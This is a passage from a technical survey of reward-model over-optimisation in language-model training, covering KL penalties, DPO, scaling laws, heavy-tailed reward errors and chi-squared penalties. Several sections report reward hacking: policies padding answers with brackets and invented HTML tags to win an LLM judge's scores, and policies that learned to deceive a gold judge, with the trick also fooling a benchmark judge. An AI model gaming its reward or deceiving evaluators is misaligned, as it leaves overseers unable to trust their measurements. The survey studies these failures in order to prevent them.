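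loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can over-optimise even though it involves no separate proxy and generates no new responses during training. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's judgements comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

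For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support using d and the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but they give no reason to prefer the logarithmic law over the quadratic in d.

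Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to responses missing from the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that the reference model considers equally likely. The data contains two comparisons, one where a person preferred A to B and one where a person preferred B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely, so it is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each of them 1% and C the other 98%, even though nobody has judged C. In a small artificial problem, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were missing from the data. With a separate reward model, such an error is a wrong score that affects the policy only if the policy samples that response in training, whereas in DPO the error is directly in the policy's probabilities.

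### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. They propose that the largest achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed.

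Suppose the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is then about σ√(2 log m) above the average when m is large. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others, so no policy can do better in expectation than the best of those 2M. This limit grows with √log M. The KL divergence sets a second limit of σ√(2K), because a policy K nats from its starting policy can select about as strongly as picking the best of e^K draws. The lower limit applies. Aouad and colleagues prove this for every way of using the data, with or without noise in the labels, and construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the limit.

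If the law is right, the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. When data is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

To test the law, the researchers repeated the gold-model design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the preferences, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each dataset size, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by their proxy rewards, which imitates idealised reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

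The formula a + b√log M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward (R²) when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and clean labels, it explained 99.2%, while growth in proportion to √M explained only 80% and growth in proportion to M 57%. The results therefore clearly rule out peak reward rising that quickly with more data. The evidence for the square root in √log M is weaker, because log M alone explained 99.0%. The difference between √log M and log M was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

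This fills the gap that Gao and colleagues left and casts doubt on their threshold of 2,000 comparisons, since one smooth curve fits the newer proxies from 600 comparisons upwards. But the larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The slow improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies or use human preferences, and their law describes the height of the peak but does not predict how fast answers get worse after it.

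### What a gold model cannot show

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human labellers, so it is not an artefact of the artificial judge. The exact numbers are harder to apply to human judgement, because the gold model and the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments all descend from GPT-3 and probably share some errors. If a policy exploits an error that both models make, both scores go up and the result looks like an improvement.

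One of their examples shows how far a gold reward can be from human judgement. The prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 responses, it picked an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this higher, at 0.55, although most people would surely prefer the sponge.

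A simulated annotator can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still lead to different training results. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated annotators with language models. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, close to the 66% agreement between humans. Yet policies over-optimised against reward models trained on human preferences, but not against those trained on this GPT-4 annotator's preferences. The effect returned when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Over-optimisation does not require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues found it with noise-free ones. But a simulated annotator that is more consistent than people can make a training method look safer than it is.

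Researchers also cannot use a gold model to find the mistakes people make when judging answers. Wen and colleagues could count these mistakes only because they had the correct answers. When the gold standard is human approval, or a model of it, a wrong answer counts as better if it is more persuasive.

Researchers have kept the design but used stronger gold models. Ono and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for their smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. A stronger gold model can still be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of the Qwen3 judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one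 immediately.

When policies trained against the immediate judges, the proxy reward rose and the gold reward eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned very high gold rewards, even on new prompts. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. The policies had trained only against smaller models that had learned to reason like the gold judge, never against the gold judge itself. The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, which ranked an 8-billion-parameter policy above several far stronger models for creative writing.

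## The KL penalty: what it does and what it has achieved

The KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. It only discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model to reach high-scoring responses. Whether that prevents over-optimisation depends on how often the reference model produces good responses and overrated ones, and on how much the reward model overrates the latter.

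### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Take as a candidate the policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

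β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

A response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because Z cancels it out. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so values of β from projects with different reward scales are not comparable.

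The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. Gao and colleagues use this interpretation to suggest that a larger model may provide a more accurate prior, which could explain why their larger policy did not over-optimise more than the smaller one.

### A good response and an exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary one has a reference probability of 0.90 and a proxy and true reward of 0. The good one has a probability of 0.0999 and both rewards are 2. The third is an exploit with a probability of 0.0001, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. The formula gives these optimal policies:

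| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.10% | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 44.7% | 0.90% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 63.7% | 25.7% | 2.56 | −0.01 | 2.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 4.98 | −4.96 | 9.13 |

With the penalty coefficient β at 1 or above, the policy gives the good response more often, and the exploit stays below 1%. At 0.5, the exploit cancels the whole gain, and at 0.25 the policy produces almost nothing but the exploit.

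The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. The exploit starts out 999 times rarer than the good response but scores 3 points more, so the formula multiplies its relative weight by exp(3/β). That factor is 20 when β is 1, about 400 when β is 0.5 and about 163,000 when β is 0.25. The exploit overtakes the good response when β falls to 0.43. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to detect this change.

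The best β in this example is about 0.72, which gives a true reward of 1.03. A policy that always gave the good response would earn 2 at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, which is less than the 2.98 nats at which the penalised policy has lost all its true reward. So the penalty can keep the policy close enough to the reference model to rule out the worst outcome, but it cannot steer the policy to the good response instead of the exploit, because only the reward distinguishes between them and the reward is wrong.

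### Applying the penalty and choosing β

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead use ordinary reinforcement learning and apply the penalty to each token. This works because the log-ratio for a whole response, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69, and a β of 0.1 reduces that token's reward by 0.07. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward increases by 0.07. The reward model's score is added only once, at the end of the response.

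Longer responses are penalised more because the log-ratios are summed over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. With β at 0.1, the penalty is half a point for the shorter response and 10 points for the longer one, and 10 points would outweigh most rewards. This helps explain why developers who train models to write long chains of reasoning use a much smaller β or drop the penalty altogether.

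GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt's group of responses by their standard deviation, but it does not rescale a KL penalty that is a separate term. If the standard deviation for one prompt is 0.1, the rewards become ten times larger, and the penalty is in effect ten times weaker for that prompt.

Most developers choose β by trial and error. Ackermann and colleagues tried six values between 0.03 and 0.08 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts, and five between 0.03 and 0.15 for small Qwen models that followed instructions. This search requires a measure of true reward, such as a gold model or a win rate, because the proxy reward is always highest at the smallest β.

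Developers can instead choose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β. After each update, the controller raises β slightly if the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it slightly if the divergence is below. This removes the problem of reward scale, since a target of 10 nats means the same thing whatever the units of the reward, but the developer still has to pick the target. Others lower β on a schedule. In the summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that dividing β by 2, then 3, and so on as training progressed worked better than keeping it constant.

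### Estimators of the penalty

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator can change what the penalty does. With ρ = π_ref/π for a sampled token, the two common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 is the log-ratio from the previous section. K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less from token to token.

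In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, and K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37 nats, which is the true KL divergence.

Training does not use this average directly, however. It uses the gradient, and that depends on where the code puts the estimate. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed deduction that makes a response less worth repeating. In the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself but ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with a rule-based reward, using values of β from 0.05 to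 1. The table sets their results beside the gradient for the two-response example, where a positive number means that the penalty pushes A's probability back towards 0.5:

| Estimator and position | Average push in the example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.2 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the loss | 4.4 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.2 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

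Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average. If the policy samples A 90% of the time and B 10%, raising A's probability increases log π(A) at a rate of 1/0.9 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 1/0.1. These changes cancel when weighted by how often A and B are sampled. The term therefore only adds noise, which Shah and colleagues suspect caused the instability.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse because it deducts 2.39 from B, which the policy already produces less often than the reference model does, and only 0.14 from A. The policy therefore produces B even less often and moves further from the reference model.

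K3 in the loss, the form that GRPO made popular, pushes the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength. For each token, it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference model first instead of the policy, so its target is not exactly the optimal policy derived above. This seems to matter in practice. With β at 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

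Both stable forms of the penalty gave higher accuracy with a smaller β. The reward in these experiments was a check against the known answer, so the penalty had little over-optimisation to prevent.

Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, a benefit unrelated to errors in the reward. In asynchronous training, which saves time in large runs, the policy learns from responses that a version of itself wrote several updates earlier. This training became unstable without a penalty, but a β of just 0.005 prevented the instability in either of the two stable forms of the penalty.

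### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the penalty reduces over-optimisation. In their gold-model design, they used a range of KL penalties to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial model. If the penalty led the policy to better responses, runs with a penalty would have earned a higher gold reward at the same divergence.

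The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the policy settled at a smaller divergence and the gold reward levelled off sooner, at a value that a run without a penalty also passed through.

An idealised model of training without a penalty shows why this might happen. Each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × r), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. After 10 steps, the policy is the reference model times exp(r), rescaled, which is the optimal policy for a β of 1. After 20 steps it matches a β of 0.5, and after 40 steps a β of 0.25. The rows of the three-response table are therefore also snapshots of one unpenalised run, and in this model choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop.

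Real training deviates from this model, and runs with a penalty did reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence than runs without one. This makes sense because the optimal policy for a given β has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward, such as swapping "Sure" for "Certainly", so more of the divergence comes from changes that do. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable increase in gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

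They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they had mostly left at PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping may partly explain the result, since it also slows the drift from the initial model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. The sweep also covered only one policy size and one reward model size.

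Even if the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, it can still be useful. To stop at the right moment, a developer has to measure the true reward during the run. A penalised policy settles on its own and can train for longer without getting worse. But if β is too small, the policy settles past the peak in true reward, and its answers still get worse.

### School maths with and without a penalty

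Ackermann and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. In some runs a rule checked the answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as judge, with the correct answer in front of it. All the runs also rewarded the policy for following a set format. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training:

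| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

When trained on the judge's scores without a KL penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In the smaller policy's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give them high scores.

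The penalty is well suited to stopping this kind of exploit, because it is large for strange text. The judge's mark was worth up to 2 points, and with β at 0.05, 40 nats of KL deducts the same amount. If the policy almost always produces a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, that token adds 6.9 nats, so six of them are enough to cancel the largest possible gain. The penalty would be much smaller for an exploit written in ordinary, fluent prose.

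With the rule, an odd string of brackets cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the penalty mostly prevents useful changes to the model. The 0.5B model had a lot of room to improve from its initial accuracy of 3%, which probably reflects a failure to use the required format as much as an inability to do the maths. It scored 8 percentage points lower with the penalty than without it, while the 1.5B model, which started at 37.5%, scored barely lower.

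The collapse to 1.9% does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same KL divergence. The GSM8K figures compare policies at the end of training, when the unpenalised ones had probably moved much further from their starting point. Even if the penalty only stopped the policy early, it would easily beat a run that continued long past its peak. To show that it does more, researchers would need to compare it with the best checkpoint of the unpenalised run. The GSM8K researchers' instruction-following experiments on AlpacaFarm provide some evidence of this kind, because a tuned penalty beat no penalty even though they stopped all the runs early.

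Each 1.5B figure on GSM8K comes from a single run. The 0.5B figures are averages of three runs, and with the judge, the difference between 20.7% and 24.2% is within the variation between runs. The strong evidence for the penalty therefore comes from one pair of runs, though a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues also carried over their β from earlier experiments without tuning it for maths. A smaller value might have hurt the 0.5B model less under the rule. They tried a third method, which penalises large gradients instead of distance, and it gave the highest accuracy in all four settings. The KL penalty therefore protected the model from the judge's errors, but the gradient penalty worked better.

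### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers' practice largely matches the GSM8K results. They generally keep the KL penalty when training against learned reward models and often drop it when rewards come from rules, as in the training of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3.

The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, and the penalty holds it back. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reply in *Scaling Up RL* that this applies mainly to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and kept the penalty with a β of 0.0001.

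Their main concern was entropy collapse, in which the policy's outputs become nearly identical early in training. GRPO then stalls, because the responses in a group earn nearly the same reward. In an ablation, entropy dropped sharply without a KL penalty and stayed higher with one. Changing PPO's clipping range to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster also helped, and the team used both.

A β of 0.0001 does little to stop a policy from exploiting the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a policy that has moved 100 nats from the reference model loses only 0.01 points. Yet *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, probably because the reward contributes less once there is little left to gain. The team responded by resetting the reference model.

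Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits neither camp, because its penalty does not measure distance from the initial model. In each round, the previous policy, π_old, writes a group of responses, and training minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old))²

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and τ plays the role of β. The bracket is zero when π = π_old exp((r − r̄)/τ), which is the optimal policy from the start of this section with last round's policy as the reference model. The term limits how far the policy moves in one round. It does not stop the policy from moving just as far again in the next, so over many rounds it offers no tie to the starting point. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) traces the same design through Kimi K1.5 and versions of two newer methods, OAPL and KARL. Counting Kimi K2 as a model that kept the KL penalty, as Ackermann and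 colleagues do, is therefore correct only in a loose sense.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar short-range penalty in GRPO, the baseline for its own method. When training models from scratch, the researchers gave GRPO a penalty of 0.04 towards the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. When they removed it and rewarded the model only at the end of each task, GRPO collapsed and its errors increased during training. On GSM8K, where they started from an existing language model, they used a penalty of only 0.001.

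Nearly all the other recipes from 2026 start from GRPO, and they differ mainly in the reasons behind their choices about the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on advanced science and maths problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. It guarded against one kind of exploit by multiplying the scores for accuracy and format instead of adding them, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

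*TEMPO* (2026) trains models for backtesting, which means making predictions as if from a past date. It kept a KL penalty of 0.05 towards the frozen base model after early experiments suffered from mode collapse, where a policy narrows to a few kinds of output. The penalty exempts tokens that only provide structure, such as field names, and compares each remaining token's log-ratio with the batch average, so a token that has moved less than average receives a small bonus.

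*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 and gives over-optimisation as the reason. The frozen reference model is the expert reviewer from the first stage of training. The researchers call their results exploratory because they did not use held-out papers to choose the final model.

Some developers now use other methods to preserve what a model already knows, which was part of the penalty's original purpose. Kimi K2's training mixed in hand-picked examples of good responses, much as InstructGPT's mixed in pretraining text. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. Throughout these stages, the developers used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, to keep later stages from erasing skills learned in earlier ones.

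## When a small KL distance does not protect quality

KL divergence is an average over responses, so a policy can stay very close to the reference model overall even if a tiny share of its responses are ones the reference model would almost never write. If the reward model overrates those responses by enough, they can dominate the average proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this can happen depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger.

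### Rare responses with enormous scores

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every s > 0,

e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent light-tailed quantities is unusually large, both are usually fairly large. When the quantities are heavy-tailed, one is usually enormous and the other ordinary.

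Suppose that a response from the reference model has a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises the total probability of those responses to 10/t and otherwise leaves the reference model's preferences alone. Each of those responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about 10 to the average proxy reward. When t is 10,000, their probability goes from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000, and the KL divergence is

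0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

When t is a million, the same gain requires a KL distance of only 0.00015 nats. The distance falls because the probability being moved shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm multiplying it grows very slowly.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL allowance, however small, some policy reaches the target within the allowance. The proof applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so any distribution over texts can be turned into next-token probabilities.

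The true reward barely changes, since 999 responses in 1,000 are the usual ones. As the KL divergence approaches zero, a light-tailed true reward becomes no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Raising β doesn't prevent it, because the policy can gain 10 points of learned reward, or 10,000, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The usual formula gives no optimal policy here because its normalising total Z is infinite.

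Simply selecting the responses with the highest proxy reward also fails when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds independent noise that exceeds x with probability 1/x². Responses with a proxy reward above 20, about the top 1 in 400, have an average true reward of only 0.10. Above 100, about the top 1 in 10,000, the average is 0.02. With normal noise of variance 1 instead, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 100 has an average true reward of 1.77. Under heavy-tailed noise, stricter selection eventually brings the average true reward back to 0, where it started.

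This could explain a rise and fall in true reward, but not a fall below the starting point. In the school maths run where accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, the answers that the reward model overrated must have been worse than ordinary ones.

### When weakening the penalty is safe

The opposite theorem covers light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. Suppose, for example, that the true reward and the error are both standard normal. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp((true reward + error)/β), which is exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β), so it selects for the two separately. Each ends up with a mean of 1/β, so half of the proxy reward is true reward, as in the earlier best-of-n example.

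Independence is the assumption that fails in practice. A reward model that overrates padding or false confidence makes its largest errors on particular kinds of answer. Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward, but only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error at all. Hard selection on the proxy then picks responses from that noisy band, because a large error is a much easier route to a high score than an exceptional true reward. The true reward stops at 1 instead of growing for ever. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the band a response with a higher true reward needs less luck, so selection favours the top edge.)

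They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, but they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example where t is 10,000, a run that sampled a million responses would have about a 1% chance of including any of the overrated ones. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalised training, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy at that target can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the divergence this adds by giving up some quality elsewhere.

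Bounding the reward removes the extreme case. Rewards from a rule that awards 0 or 1, or from a judge that marks from 1 to 5, are already bounded. Clipping a learned reward would also bound it, but can introduce a new error if extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### The tails of two open reward models

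Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the other scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because developers don't start from a model that writes random tokens.

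Sampling gives little information about very rare responses, so the researchers also ran an automated search for text that Starling scores highly. The best text it found scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the reverse, a huge gain in reward with almost no KL divergence.

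This is reassuring about these two models, but the evidence is limited. A sample of 16,000 can't show the shape of the tail at 1 in 100 million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Both reward models are small and old by current standards. Light tails also don't prevent over-optimisation when errors depend on the response, which is the more common problem.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

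A developer can check how well the proxy tracks quality on ordinary responses, even without knowing the tail of its error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this relationship. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over responses from the reference model, is r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference model. The definition excludes proxies that had no positive correlation with the true reward to begin with, but it places no limit on a proxy's errors on responses the reference model never produces. It is also stricter than over-optimisation, since a policy can be well past its peak true reward and still be better than the model it started from.

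Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference model's average, and each σ is a standard deviation over the reference model's responses. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

The bound comes from writing the proxy, in units of its standard deviation, as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference model to π raises the average remainder by at most √χ². Any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²)·√χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

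The previous section's example had an ordinary response, a good one and an exploit that the reference model produces once in 10,000 times. The proxy's correlation with the true reward there is 0.986, yet the proxy is hackable. For the optimal KL-penalised policies, the bound gives:

| β | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | at least +0.23 | +0.26 |
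| 1 | 0.44 | 2.1 | at least +0.60 | +0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 666 | at least −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 0.25 | 9.13 | 9,877 | at least −5.19 | −5.16 |

The guarantee becomes negative once the exploit dominates, even though the proxy reward is still rising. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, KL divergence grows about sevenfold and χ² divergence about 300-fold.

The bound's weak point is that it requires an estimate of r. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference model would miss the exploit about 90% of the time. In those cases the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, because the proxy and the true reward agree on the other two responses, and the bound would imply that no penalty is needed.

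### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL divergence averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, while χ² averages the ratio π/π_ref and subtracts 1. When β is 0.5, the exploit is 2,574 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 7.9. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell towards zero as t increased, but χ² is about 100 for every t. If the chance of exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, χ² would also fall towards zero for the same change to the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound excludes such cases because it requires the proxy to have a finite variance.

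In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) bound the error of a reward model learned from preference data. They prove that its error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly its error on the reference model's responses times √(1 + χ²). They therefore penalise the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under this penalty can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference model, whereas with KL alone the factor can reach exp(R/β). For a range of 5 and a β of 0.5, those limits are 11 and about 22,000.

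In the three-response example with β at 0.5, the combined penalty holds the exploit to 0.08% of responses, compared with 25.7% under KL alone. With β at 0.1, the policy gives the good response 99.6% of the time and has a true reward of 1.97 out of a possible 2. The highest true reward under any KL penalty alone was 1.03. But the combined penalty succeeds here only because the exploit is much rarer than the good response. It would have suppressed an equally rare but excellent answer just as strongly.

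### Tests of χ² penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in a gold-model experiment with a language model and in four simulated control tasks. For the language model, the median true reward over five runs was:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

The researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. The results are strong evidence that a penalty helps, but only weak evidence that χ² is better than KL, since the gap of 0.13 between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the gold model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

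In the control tasks, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used χ² or KL. A penalty on individual actions allows small changes that accumulate. In a simulation of insulin dosing, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the divergence between the situations that the trained and reference policies reach worked much better with either measure. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the outcome then also depends on how the environment responds.

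Huang and colleagues tested their penalty by changing one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with χ² | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
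| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

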